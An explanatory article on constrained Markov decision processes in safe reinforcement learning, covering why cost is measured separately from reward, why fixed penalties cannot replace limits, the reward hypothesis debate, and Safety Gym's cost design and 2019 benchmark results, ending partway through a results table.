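# Why constrained Markov decision processes measure cost separately from reward

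## What a constrained decision process measures

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of sequential decisions in which an agent earns as much reward as it can while keeping the average total of another quantity, the cost, under a limit. Engineers used such models in the 1980s to run computer and communication networks. The CMDP has since become the usual starting point for safe reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error while respecting limits on harm or resource use. The cost is measured separately from the reward and is not just the reward with a minus sign. If it were, a short calculation shows that the limit would add nothing to the problem of maximizing reward.

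### States, actions, reward and limits

A robot that carries parcels around an office building can serve as an example. Its state at any moment is everything that affects what can happen next, such as where it stands, which parcels it holds and who is in the corridor. Its actions include moving forward, waiting and handing over a parcel. Each action leads to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, which is what "Markov" means. A policy, written π, is the robot's rule for choosing actions. The rule may include chance. For example, at a crowded corner the robot might wait with probability 0.7 and go ahead with probability 0.3.

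At each step t the robot also receives a number r_t, the reward. The designer decides what earns it, here 1 for each delivered parcel and 0 at every other step. The return is the total reward over a run. Luck affects any single run, so designers compare policies by their expected return, the average over very many runs:

J_r(π) = E[ r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + … ]

E stands for the average when the robot follows π. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a parcel delivered ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the total, while one delivered now adds 1. If a task has a fixed number of steps (its horizon), as a shift does, γ can be 1, and the return is then a plain sum. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the only goal is to find the policy with the largest J_r.

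A CMDP adds further numbers to the record. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write the problem in its standard form:

maximise J_r(π) over all policies π, subject to J_ci(π) ≤ d_i for i = 1, …, m

Here m is the number of costs. The cost signal c_i gives one number at every step, as the reward does, and J_ci(π) is the expected total of those numbers under π. The budget d_i is the highest expected total the designer will accept. A policy is feasible if it keeps within all m budgets, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected return. Because the problem limits the costs but does not minimise them, a feasible policy that uses its full budgets is better than one that stays far below them if its expected return is higher.

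Measuring cost separately from reward predates its current use in safety research. In *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, Beutler and Ross (1985) studied a system that earns a reward and incurs a cost at every step, each depending on the state and the action. They maximised the long-run average reward under a hard limit on the long-run average cost. One limit they had in mind was on how often a system crashes.

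### Two shifts with the same reward

Suppose the delivery robot works two shifts and delivers eight parcels in each, at the same times. It touches nobody in the first shift but bumps into five people in the second. The reward logs are identical, with eight ones in the same places and zeros elsewhere. Any formula would give the same result for both logs, so nobody could work out from the logs alone which shift was which.

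Telling the two shifts apart requires a contact sensor on the robot and a second logged number, called an indicator cost, which is 1 at each step when the robot bumps into a person and 0 otherwise. This cost totals 0 for the first shift and 5 for the second. A policy that always produces shifts like the first therefore has J_c = 0, and one that always produces shifts like the second has J_c = 5. Both have J_r = 8, but if the designer sets a budget of d = 1, only the first policy is feasible.

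In practice the two logs will often be correlated. A robot that stops after every bump has less time for deliveries, so its reward partly reflects the contacts. But it reflects only the time lost, and a robot that bumps people and drives on loses none. It might even save time if people learn to get out of its way.

A designer can include contacts in the reward by subtracting a penalty for each one. The penalty may be fixed, or it may be a Lagrange multiplier that training adjusts. Either way, computing the new reward requires a count of the contacts, so the second measurement must exist before the penalty can be applied.

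### What happens if the cost is the negative of the reward

Now suppose a designer skips the sensor and sets c = −r, with the same horizon and the same discount factor for both. Every term in the cost total is then the negative of the matching term in the return, so

J_c(π) = −J_r(π)

for every policy. The constraint J_c(π) ≤ d becomes −J_r(π) ≤ d, or

J_r(π) ≥ −d.

Suppose the constraint sets a minimum on return, which the agent is already maximising. Let π_best be the policy with the highest return when there is no constraint. If π_best reaches the minimum, it is feasible, and it is still the best choice because no other policy has a higher return. If π_best falls short, every other policy does too, and the problem has no solution.

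Suppose the best policy averages eight deliveries a shift. A budget of d = −6 requires at least six, which excludes only policies that would have lost to the best policy anyway. A budget of d = −10 requires at least ten, which excludes every policy. No value of d makes the robot choose a different policy from the one it would have chosen with no budget.

The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. It checks whether any policy can satisfy a single constraint by ignoring the objective, pushing the constrained signal as far as possible in the permitted direction, and comparing the result with the threshold. When the constrained signal is the reward itself, this check solves the original problem, so it already finds the best policy and the constraint adds nothing.

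Rescaling the reward or adding a constant does not help. Let c = −αr + β, with α positive, and let every run last exactly T steps. Write G for the sum 1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1), which is simply T when γ = 1. Then

J_c(π) = −αJ_r(π) + βG,

and the constraint becomes J_r(π) ≥ (βG − d)/α. The right-hand side is a fixed number, so this is once more a minimum on the return, and the argument goes through as before. Costs of this kind can look like new information. Imagine that the designer logs "idle steps", 1 at every step without a delivery and 0 at every step with one. In a shift of 480 steps the total is 480 minus the number of deliveries, whatever the robot does. A budget of 474 idle steps is a demand for six deliveries under another name.

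The conditions in this argument are all necessary. If α is negative, the constraint becomes a ceiling on the return. This changes the best policy, though few designers want to cap deliveries. If the robot can end its shift early, the total contributed by β depends on the length of the shift. Eight deliveries in 480 steps leave 472 idle steps, and seven deliveries in 300 steps leave 293, so a budget of 400 idle steps rules out the policy with more deliveries. The relation between cost and reward must also be a straight line. A cost of 1 for every step with a negative reward breaks this condition, because it counts the bad steps, while in the return good steps can cancel them.

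The argument also fails when the reward and the cost have different discount factors, which is common. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the cost a separate discount factor, and *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discounts the reward but sums the cost without discounting. Suppose γ = 0.5 for the reward, and the robot must choose between delivering one parcel now and three parcels two steps later. The returns are 1 and 0.75, so it delivers the one parcel. Now add the cost c = −r, undiscounted, with a budget of −2. This requires at least two parcels, so the robot has to wait for the three. The constraint changes the robot's choice without a new sensor, because the designer has added up the same log in two ways. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* covers a general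 version, in which the objective and the constraints mix several discount factors, and gives production as a field where such problems arise. None of these exceptions applies to the two shifts, because their reward logs match at every step and every way of adding them up gives the same result for both.

### Two meanings of the word "cost"

The cost in a constrained decision process is a separate quantity from the reward. People may think otherwise partly because operations research and control theory use the word differently. They usually state a problem as minimising a quantity, such as delay, fuel or error, and call that quantity the cost. Minimising it is the same as maximising its negative, so in that tradition the cost is the reward with its sign reversed.

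The standard reference on CMDPs, Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), considers a single controller with several objectives, among them short delays and high throughput. According to the publisher's description, the controller should minimize one "cost objective" while keeping the "other cost objectives" within set bounds. "Cost" here refers both to the quantity being minimized, which is what a reinforcement learning researcher would call the reward with its sign flipped, and to the quantities under a limit.

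*Reinforcement Learning for Constrained and Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Gattami, Bai and Aggarwal, 2019) sets out in full an example from the book that shows how cost and reward can differ. Customers join a queue for a single server. In each time slot, the controller chooses how likely the server is to finish a job and how likely a new customer is to arrive. A delay cost depends on the number of customers in the queue, a service cost rises with the speed of the server, and a throughput cost rises as the controller lets fewer customers in. The controller minimises the expected discounted delay cost while keeping the other two costs within bounds v¹ and v².

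Gattami and colleagues then rewrite the problem with rewards. The delay cost c becomes a reward r = −c to maximise. The service cost c¹ becomes a second reward, r¹ = −c¹ + v¹(1 − γ), whose discounted total must be at least zero. The factor 1 − γ spreads the bound over the steps so that the discounted pieces add up to v¹. They convert the throughput cost in the same way. Nothing in the problem is now called a cost, but there are still three separate quantities. Apart from the added constant, r¹ is the negative of the service cost, but the controller maximises r, not r¹.

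In examples like this one, the limited costs usually conflict with the objective, which is why a limit affects the choice of policy. Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005), in *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, describe a transmitter that should keep delay low within limits on average and peak power. The surest way to cut delay is to transmit at full power, since that raises the chance that a message gets through. The best policy for delay therefore uses the most power, and a power limit forces a different choice. With c = −r, this conflict cannot arise because the best policy for the reward always has the lowest cost.

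*Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (2025) keeps the older usage, minimising one running cost while others have upper bounds. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* instead calls everything a reward, and maximises one reward function under constraints on others. Kushwaha and colleagues, whose formula appears above, gloss costs as "negative rewards", but their own first example of a cost is an indicator of entering an unsafe state, which need not be the negative of anything in the reward. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines its objective as total negative reward and also has a separate cost function, so two quantities to keep low appear within a few lines of each other. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a paper on motion planning for automated driving, is more careful, and explains that a CMDP differs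 from an ordinary decision process in allowing "a clear separation of reward and safety signals".

### What the designer has to choose

The formula J_ci(π) ≤ d_i does not specify which quantity c_i records, how its values at each step combine into a total, or how large d_i is.

A cost can be an indicator for an unsafe set of states and actions or a continuous function of the distance to a boundary, as Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022) note in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, uses both kinds. Its agents incur a cost of 1 for exceeding a speed limit, leaving a permitted region, or letting a restricted limb touch the ground. Other costs grow with the size of the breach, such as how far the agent rises above a height threshold. The choice can change which of two behaviors is worse. Five light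 brushes are worse than one hard knock if the delivery robot's sensor counts contacts, but the knock may well be worse if the sensor measures force.

The standard formula is only one way to state a safety limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ones. Some cap an expected total, some cap the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, and some cap the cost at every step. Suppose the robot bumps five people in one shift out of five and nobody in the other four. The expected number of contacts is 1 per shift, and the probability of a shift with any contact is 0.2. This policy therefore violates a cap of 0.5 on the expected number but satisfies a cap of 0.5 on the probability. The probability of any contact can never exceed the expected number of contacts, so a cap on the expected number is always at least as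 strict as the same cap on the probability.

A newer proposal, *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026), limits the expected future cost after every history the agent can reach, whereas the standard formula limits it only from the start. This could matter even with c = −r, because the policy with the highest return might take a route that sometimes leads to a state where little reward remains, and the limit would forbid that route.

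The budget is an input to the mathematical problem. In *CRAX*, the safety bound is adjustable, and tightening or loosening it changes how hard the task is. A budget can also be part of an agreement. Altman's *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* describes ATM networks, which were designed to carry voice, video and data together, and in which a user's session could be covered by a contract with the network. The contract set bounds on delay, lost data and throughput throughout the session, provided the user's traffic stayed within the agreed average and maximum rates.

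## A two-state example of why a fixed penalty does not replace a limit

Subtracting a fixed penalty from the delivery robot's reward for each contact does not replace a limit on contacts. Csaba Szepesvári, a reinforcement learning researcher, set out a two-state problem in his 2020 post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. It is enough to test whether the right penalty would lead the robot to make as many contacts as the limit would have allowed.

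### The best policy uses chance

The agent starts in one of two states, left or right. On the right it can only stay, which earns a reward of 1. On the left it can stay, for a reward of 0, or move to the right, for a reward of 1. The cost is 1 for moving, 0 for staying on the left and −1 for staying on the right, and the budget is 0. (Szepesvári reverses the signs and calls this a second reward, which must average at least zero.) The discount factor is 0, so only the first step counts.

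Suppose the agent starts on the left in 75% of runs, and let p be the probability that it then stays. Its expected return and expected cost are

J_r = 0.75(1 − p) + 0.25 = 1 − 0.75p

J_c = 0.75(1 − p) − 0.25 = 0.5 − 0.75p

The budget requires J_c ≤ 0, so p must be at least 2/3. The return falls as p rises, so the best feasible policy has p = 2/3 and a return of 0.5. The credit from the 25% of runs that start on the right offsets the cost of a move in another 25%.

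There are only two deterministic policies. Always moving earns 1, but its expected cost of 0.5 exceeds the limit. Never moving is feasible but earns 0.25, half of what the best feasible policy earns.

The correct p also depends on how often runs start in each state. If 90% start on the left, p has to be 8/9. In an ordinary decision process, some policy is best from every start, but here the best behaviour on the left depends on how often the agent starts elsewhere. Szepesvári cites a result from Altman's book that a problem with n constraints always has a best policy that randomises in at most n states.

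### What each price does

Now drop the budget and subtract the cost at a price λ. The agent maximises

J_r − λJ_c = 1 − 0.5λ + 0.75p(λ − 1)

If λ is below 1, the last term is negative and the agent sets p = 0, so it always moves and breaks the limit. If λ is above 1, the agent sets p = 1 and never moves. If λ equals 1, the term vanishes and every policy scores 0.5, including those that break the limit. Raising λ from 0.99 to 1.01 therefore drops the expected cost from 0.5 to −0.25, and finer tuning cannot produce a value in between.

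Redesigning the reward does not help either. Let a, b and e be any rewards for staying on the left, moving, and staying on the right. The expected total is 0.75(pa + (1 − p)b) + 0.25e, which is a straight line in p. A straight line is either flat or highest at one of its ends, so no choice of a, b and e makes p = 2/3 the only best policy.

The argument depends on letting the agent choose actions at random. If the designer forbids this, any penalty above 1 yields the best remaining policy. Szepesvári gives some good reasons to forbid it. For example, a company may struggle to explain why chance decides what each visitor to its website sees. But ruling out randomness makes the general problem much harder. Even checking whether a feasible policy without randomness exists is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every large case.

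### The Lagrangian and its multiplier

The price of 1 is still special. To see why, write the return and the limit in one formula, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The constrained problem is equivalent to a game in which one player chooses the policy to maximize L, and an opponent then chooses the multiplier λ ≥ 0 to minimize it. If the policy exceeds the cost limit, the opponent can make L arbitrarily low by raising λ. If the policy is within the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves J_r. The first player should therefore choose the policy with the highest J_r among those within the limit, which is also the solution to the constrained problem.

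If the opponent instead chooses the penalty λ first, the best reply in the two-state problem is worth the larger of 1 − 0.5λ (always move) and 0.25 + 0.25λ (never move). The opponent minimizes this value by choosing λ = 1, where both equal 0.5, the return of the best feasible policy. This penalty therefore gives the correct value for the problem, but it does not identify the best feasible policy, because many other policies tie with it at λ = 1.

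Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who is certain to play each option a third of the time, every strategy breaks even. But if the opponent can change strategy, the only safe choice is to play each option equally often. Similarly, always moving ties with the best policy while the penalty stays at 1, but does worse if the penalty can rise.

In practice nobody knows the right price beforehand, so training adjusts it. After each round, the Lagrange multiplier changes according to

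λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c(π) − d))

where η is a step size. The price rises while the agent is over budget and falls while there is slack. Take η = 0.1, start at λ = 0, and let the agent adopt the best policy for the current price, moving whenever there is a tie. It begins by always moving, which is 0.5 over budget, so the price climbs by 0.05 a round and reaches 1 after 20 rounds. One more round of moving takes it to 1.05. The agent now stops moving, which leaves it 0.25 under budget, and two such rounds bring the price back to 1. From then on the pattern repeats: one round of moving, two of staying.

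Over each cycle, the agent stays in two out of every three rounds, with an average cost of 0 and an average return of 0.5. These averages match the best feasible policy, although no single round does. A designer who stops training and keeps the latest policy will get one of the two extremes.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same problem in a patrol task. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the task. A deterministic policy always leaves the base by the same exit, so it neglects one region, and no fixed weighting of the three rewards rules such policies out.

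Their remedy is to keep updating the multiplier after training. The agent learns a policy for every value of the multiplier, treating the current value as part of its state. They prove that the long-run averages then meet every limit with probability one, and that the return falls short of the best by at most an amount proportional to the step size. In the two-state problem, the agent repeats the three-round cycle for as long as it runs.

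Szepesvári proposes changing the policy in small steps and the multiplier in larger ones. In a simulation with one state and two actions, the policy then settled on the right probability. When the policy changed in larger steps than the multiplier, it kept swinging between the extremes. He says nearly all the papers that use two speeds change the policy faster. He had not seen a complete proof that his own order works in general.

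### When no price works

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a problem that, unlike the two-state one, has no correct penalty. The task is to choose x between 0 and π/2 to minimize cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit, say 0.5. Over this range cos x falls and sin x rises as x increases, so the answer is the largest permitted value, x = π/6, where cos x is about 0.87.

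With a fixed penalty, the designer minimises cos x + c sin x instead. For any penalty weight c, this sum is concave over the range, so its minimum is at an endpoint. The sum equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. If c is below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin x is twice the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at x = 0, where sin x is well within the limit but cos x is at its maximum. If c equals 1, the two endpoints tie, so no value of c puts the minimum at π/6. The Lagrange multiplier for this problem is about 0.58, and with that weight π/6 maximises the sum over the whole range.

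A CMDP avoids this problem because the agent can choose at random between any two policies. The achievable pairs of return and cost therefore form a convex set, and every point on the best trade-off curve is optimal for some fixed penalty. Similarly, a coin flip between x = 0 and x = π/2 would keep the average of sin x at 0.5 and lower the average of cos x to 0.5. But a designer who has to ship one trained network must choose a single x.

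An adjustable multiplier can reach π/6, but not with the simple update above, which either oscillates or gets stuck at one end of the range. Ramirez and colleagues had to damp the update by making the multiplier respond to the current breach as well as the accumulated ones. It then reached the right answer at every limit they tested.

They also measured how much work it takes to find a usable penalty coefficient when one exists. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and wanted at most half of its weights to be active, to within one percentage point. They tried a very low and a very high coefficient, then repeatedly halved the interval between them on a logarithmic scale.

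| Training run | Price | Active weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

Each run took about eight minutes, and adjusting a multiplier during training added less than 2% to that. The paper notes, citing earlier work, that a constrained method can reach the target in one run. It adds that overshooting the target harms performance, but this experiment gives little sign of that. Training accuracy was above 99.9% in all seven runs, so the loss here was in computing time.

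Another of their experiments shows the loss in accuracy. A simple classifier had to sort 400 points into two classes while giving class 0 an average probability of at least 70%. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 values from 0 to 100, using each both as a fixed penalty weight and as the step size for updating a multiplier (the "dual step-size"). None of the 20 fixed weights gave 70%. A weight of 1 gave 54%, and the next weight, 2.15, gave 75% with an accuracy of 74%. As step sizes, 15 of the 20 values reached the target, with an accuracy of 84%. The five smallest failed, including zero, which never changes the multiplier.

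The researchers concede that a finer sweep might find a suitable fixed penalty in the gap between 1 and 2.15, since nearly all the successful multipliers ended at 1.83. Their point is that a poorly chosen penalty gives training a different target, whereas a poorly chosen step size makes training slow to reach the stated one.

Their last argument is about accountability. A limit is a public claim about the system that is either true or false, so anyone who loosens it visibly changes the requirement. Lowering a penalty loosens the requirement just as much, but it looks like routine tuning. A team might be told to keep a fairness gap at zero, let it widen a little in exchange for accuracy, and then report only the accuracy. This is a good reason to write the limit down, but it has less bearing on how to train. A team can publish a limit, train with penalties and test the result against the limit,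 as in the search for 50% active weights.

Ramirez and colleagues recommend a penalty for a mild preference or a quantity with no meaningful threshold, since a hard limit would impose a threshold that the problem does not have. They accept that fixed penalties fit easily into existing software and often give adequate results. Constrained training can oscillate or diverge, especially when it estimates the cost from small batches of data, and the damping that fixes this needs its own tuning. A model can also meet a limit on its training data and break it on new data, but they reply that a penalty offers no better protection against this.

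### The dispute over the reward hypothesis

These examples bear on the reward hypothesis. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed that every goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single received number. Szepesvári concluded that this is too narrow for problems with limits on expected totals, because combining the rewards into one number is not enough to solve them.

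Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal has to be like for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a ranking of gambles, where each gamble is a set of possible histories with their probabilities. They prove that a reward for each step, with a discount that may vary from step to step, reproduces the ranking if and only if it meets five conditions:

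- **Completeness:** the ranking compares any two gambles, even if only to call them equal.
- **Transitivity:** it contains no cycles.
- **Independence:** mixing two gambles with the same third one, at the same odds, never reverses their order.
- **Continuity:** if A ranks above B and B above C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the gap between them by that step's discount.

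A limit on an average can break independence. In the two-state problem, never moving ranks above always moving because always moving exceeds the limit. Suppose each policy is used in only one run out of three, and the agent never moves in the other two. The first mixture is still never moving and earns 0.25. The second is the best feasible policy and earns 0.5, so the ranking reverses. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar reversal from four two-step histories.

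Continuity also fails. If A uses the whole budget and C exceeds it, mixing any chance of C into A, however small, makes the mixture infeasible and ranks it below a feasible B, and no probability makes the mixture and B equally preferred.

Bowling and colleagues infer that constrained problems do not always fit their notion of a goal. One could conclude that the hypothesis fails for such problems. The alternative, that a rational designer would not set average limits, is hard to accept. Anyone who limits how often a system may crash treats one more risk as acceptable if the system takes few others, which violates the independence axiom.

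Whether a reward can express a task also depends on what counts as expressing it. Skalse and Abate, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the order of the others matters. They prove that a single reward on the same states can replace several only if the task is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum of them. Maximising one reward subject to a minimum on another does not satisfy this condition unless every policy meets the minimum, no policy exceeds it, or the two rewards rank all policies alike (as they do when c = −r).

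They also consider a weaker standard, in which a task is a single desired policy. If that policy is deterministic, a suitable reward always exists. This is of limited help because the designer would need to know the policy before writing the reward.

*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) studies a wider family of problems, where the goal can be any convex function of how often the agent takes each action in each state. The family includes constrained problems and the task of visiting all states as evenly as possible. Every fixed reward has a best policy that doesn't choose actions at random, but some of these goals do not, so no fixed reward can have the same set of solutions as those goals.

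The paper's title is still fair, because the learner needs only one reward at a time, provided that something outside the learner keeps track of the limit and changes the reward. The paper's method sets an ordinary learning algorithm against an opponent that changes the reward after every round. The average of the resulting policies approaches the solution, with an error at most of order 1/√K after K rounds. The three-round cycle in the two-state problem is a small example of this.

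### Adding the cost so far to the state

All these negative results concern rewards defined on the original states. If the state also includes the agent's accumulated cost, the reward for an action can depend on how much of the budget has been used, and penalties can achieve much more.

One kind of limit needs no penalty. In *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan and Zhu (2024) require the total cost to stay within budget at every moment of every run. Their example is a car's fuel, where staying within budget on average is not enough. They add the running total to the state and remove every action that might take it over the budget. The result is an ordinary decision process with the original reward, which standard algorithms can solve and which does not require a randomized policy.

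This limit is stricter than an average one. In the two-state problem, it forbids every move and leaves a return of 0.25. It also makes solving a CMDP NP-hard, even with a single state and two actions, because the problem then includes packing the most valuable items into a knapsack of fixed capacity. A CMDP with average limits can be solved efficiently as a linear program.

In *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues keep the penalty but apply it only in runs that exceed the budget, whereas an ordinary Lagrangian penalizes cost in every run, even those that stay within the budget. They prove that any penalty above a certain level yields a policy that satisfies the limit on average cost. The proof does not show that this policy is optimal, and their example suggests that it may not be.

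In that example, an agent chooses among three routes with an average budget of 4. Two of the routes earn 8 at a cost of 5, and the third earns 3 at a cost of 3. The agent must give each route a probability of at least 0.1. With the new penalty, a coefficient of 1.1 is enough to make the agent prefer the third route, while the Lagrangian needs 2.6. In both cases, the agent then takes the third route 80% of the time and earns an average of 4. Taking it half the time would earn 5.5 on average and cost exactly 4. Neither coefficient produces that policy because, as in the two-state problem, the agent jumps from one extreme to the other. Jiang and colleagues' learning algorithm for discrete actions lowers the coefficient by 5% whenever recent runs have all stayed within budget, down to a set minimum, to keep the agent from becoming too cautious.

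A fixed reward that does handle an average limit came in September 2026. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, consider an agent that runs indefinitely under a limit on its long-run average cost. They add to the state a backlog z, the amount by which the total cost so far exceeds what the limit allows. If a step changes the backlog from z to z′, the agent receives

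r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′)

The function Φ is zero while the backlog is negative, then curves upward, and finally becomes a straight line. The formula stays fixed, but a further breach adds a smaller penalty when the backlog is small than when it is large.

Over time the Φ terms cancel in pairs, so the agent's total is its ordinary reward minus Φ of the final backlog. If the agent plays the two-state problem repeatedly, each move adds 1 to the backlog and each start on the right removes 1. Letting moves outnumber right-hand starts raises the agent's total until the slope of Φ exceeds 1, after which an extra move lowers it. The excess of moves stays about the same however long the agent plays, so the share of runs in which it moves approaches 25%, the same share as under the best feasible policy.

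Yu and colleagues prove that over T steps both the lost reward and the total cost above the limit grow roughly as √T, so the per-step average of each shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes a finite number of states, known reward and cost functions, and a known margin by which some policy can stay below the limit. The agent still needs a limit and a cost reading at every step to update its backlog.

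## Safety Gym and the counting of collisions

In November 2019 the AI company OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments in which robots learn to move around cluttered spaces. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed that constraints become the standard way to state safety requirements in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network represents the policy. They therefore gave every environment a cost function separate from its reward function.

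### What the environment counts

Safety Gym has three robots. Point moves in a plane, with one motor for turning and another for driving. Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs with three controls in each. Each robot can be given three tasks. In Goal it must reach a series of marked positions, in Button it must press a series of highlighted buttons, and in Push it must move a box to a series of positions. The reward is a bonus for each completed goal plus smaller amounts for progress towards it.

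Five kinds of element can make a step unsafe:

| Element | What it is | What the environment counts |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Circle on the floor with no physical effect | Entering it |
| Vase | Small movable block that stands for a fragile object | Touching or moving it |
| Pillar | Fixed obstacle | Touching it |
| Button | Any button other than the highlighted one | Pressing it |
| Gremlin | Moving object | Touching it |

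Each pairing of robot and task comes in three levels. Level 0 contains nothing unsafe, Level 1 has some unsafe elements, and Level 2 has many. The 18 environments at Levels 1 and 2 have a cost. The layout changes at random at the start of every episode, which stops a robot from memorising one safe route.

At each step, Safety Gym returns an observation, a reward, a flag that marks the end of the episode, and extra information that includes the costs. An ordinary learning algorithm can therefore run in it unchanged and train on the reward alone.

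Safety Gym has a separate cost for each kind of unsafe element and a combined cost. By default, each separate cost is an indicator. The benchmark's combined cost is also an indicator, equal to 1 at any step with at least one unsafe event. A robot that spends ten steps inside a hazard while pushing a vase gets a total combined cost of 10, although it did two unsafe things at each step.

Hazards are the closest match to the example of the delivery robot's two shifts. A robot can drive across a hazard without slowing down, so a route through it and an equally long route around it earn the same reward and differ only in cost. The robot's sensors detect the hazard's circle, so a policy can learn to avoid it. Hitting a pillar incurs a cost and also reduces the reward, because the pillar blocks the robot's way.

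Safety Gym also deliberately leaves some collisions out of the cost. The Level 1 Goal environment contains a single vase, and hitting it adds no cost. Level 2 has more vases, and touching any of them adds a cost. Push treats pillars the same way, with one pillar at Level 1 that carries no cost. A total cost of zero in the Level 1 Goal environment therefore means that the robot stayed out of the hazards, though it may have hit the vase.

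Safety Gym sets no cost limit. Ray and colleagues leave that to "the human designer", and they let the algorithm determine how the costs at each step combine into a constraint.

### The case for a limit

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* announcement (2019) explains constraints with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and trips pay well enough, reckless driving can be profitable. With a constraint, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the fine is adjusted during training until the car meets it.

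Ray and colleagues argue that the right penalty weight is hard to choose because no formula converts a desired level of safety into a weight that a designer could check before training. If the weight is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.

Results from *CRAX*, the 2026 benchmark, support this. They include a version of PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. This version subtracts the cost from the reward with a fixed weight of 1. In a Goal task for the Point robot with a budget of 25, its average cost per episode was 10.2 at the easiest level, 50.2 at the next and 87.5 at the hardest. The weight was too high for the easiest level and too low for the other two. At the easiest level, a version of PPO with a Lagrange multiplier used almost the whole budget and earned a reward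 of 34.3, compared with 27.1 for the fixed penalty. The comparison does not show how well a weight tuned for each level would have worked, but it does show that a weight that keeps a robot within budget in one room may fail in a more crowded one.

Ray and colleagues also argue that constraints solve the problem of safety during training, which a penalty does not ensure even if it produces a safe policy in the end. This claim is too strong for the methods they tested. A Lagrange multiplier rises only after the agent has exceeded the budget, and their paper concedes that standard methods that store no past experience must keep having accidents to learn from them. *CRAX* analyses the training of four constrained methods in detail, and in its Push and Circle tasks all four went noticeably over budget before settling down.

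"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" prefers constraints to multi-objective reinforcement learning, which also keeps quantities separate but has no standard way to set a threshold. It argues that beyond some point, reducing the cost further usually no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. This is plausible for a motor that must stay below a certain temperature. It is less convincing for collisions, since a robot that breaks 10 vases is better than one that breaks 25. The paper's own scoring rule reflects this, because if two agents both meet the budget and earn the same return, the one with fewer unsafe steps over the whole of training ranks higher.

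They also reject definitions of safety that use only the reward, such as a limit on how much the return may vary from run to run. The delivery robot's two shifts had identical rewards, so no such limit could distinguish them. Under another definition, an agent is safe if it can undo everything it does. This rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones. For example, a delivery robot could not hand over a parcel unless it could take it back.

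A cost measured separately from reward may be reusable across tasks. A reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another, but a rule against striking people applies to both. In Safety Gym, a simple example, the reward changes with the task, but entering a hazard incurs the same cost in all three tasks and for all three robots.

The last part of their case comes from system safety, the engineering discipline behind documents such as NASA's safety programme requirements. Engineers look for hazards, meaning circumstances that can lead to harm, and constrain the system to avoid them. On this view, a hazard matters even if no harm has occurred, so it makes sense to count each step the agent spends inside a circle on the floor even though nothing in the simulation breaks.

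### The 2019 results

For their experiment, Ray and colleagues had to act as the human designer, and they chose a budget of 25 for every environment. Episodes last 1,000 steps, so up to 2.5% of steps could be unsafe on average.

The Safety Gym experiments tested five algorithms in all 18 environments, using three random seeds for each combination. PPO and a related algorithm, TRPO, optimized only the reward. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian added a Lagrange multiplier to penalize cost. The fifth algorithm was Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), published by Achiam and others in 2017. It calculates a new multiplier from scratch at every update to try to keep each successive policy within the cost limit.

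To average across environments, they divided each return by PPO's return in the same environment. They measured violation as the excess over the budget, or zero if there was none, divided by PPO's excess. The last column of the table gives the share of unsafe steps over all of training, again relative to PPO.

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Unsafe steps in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
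| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
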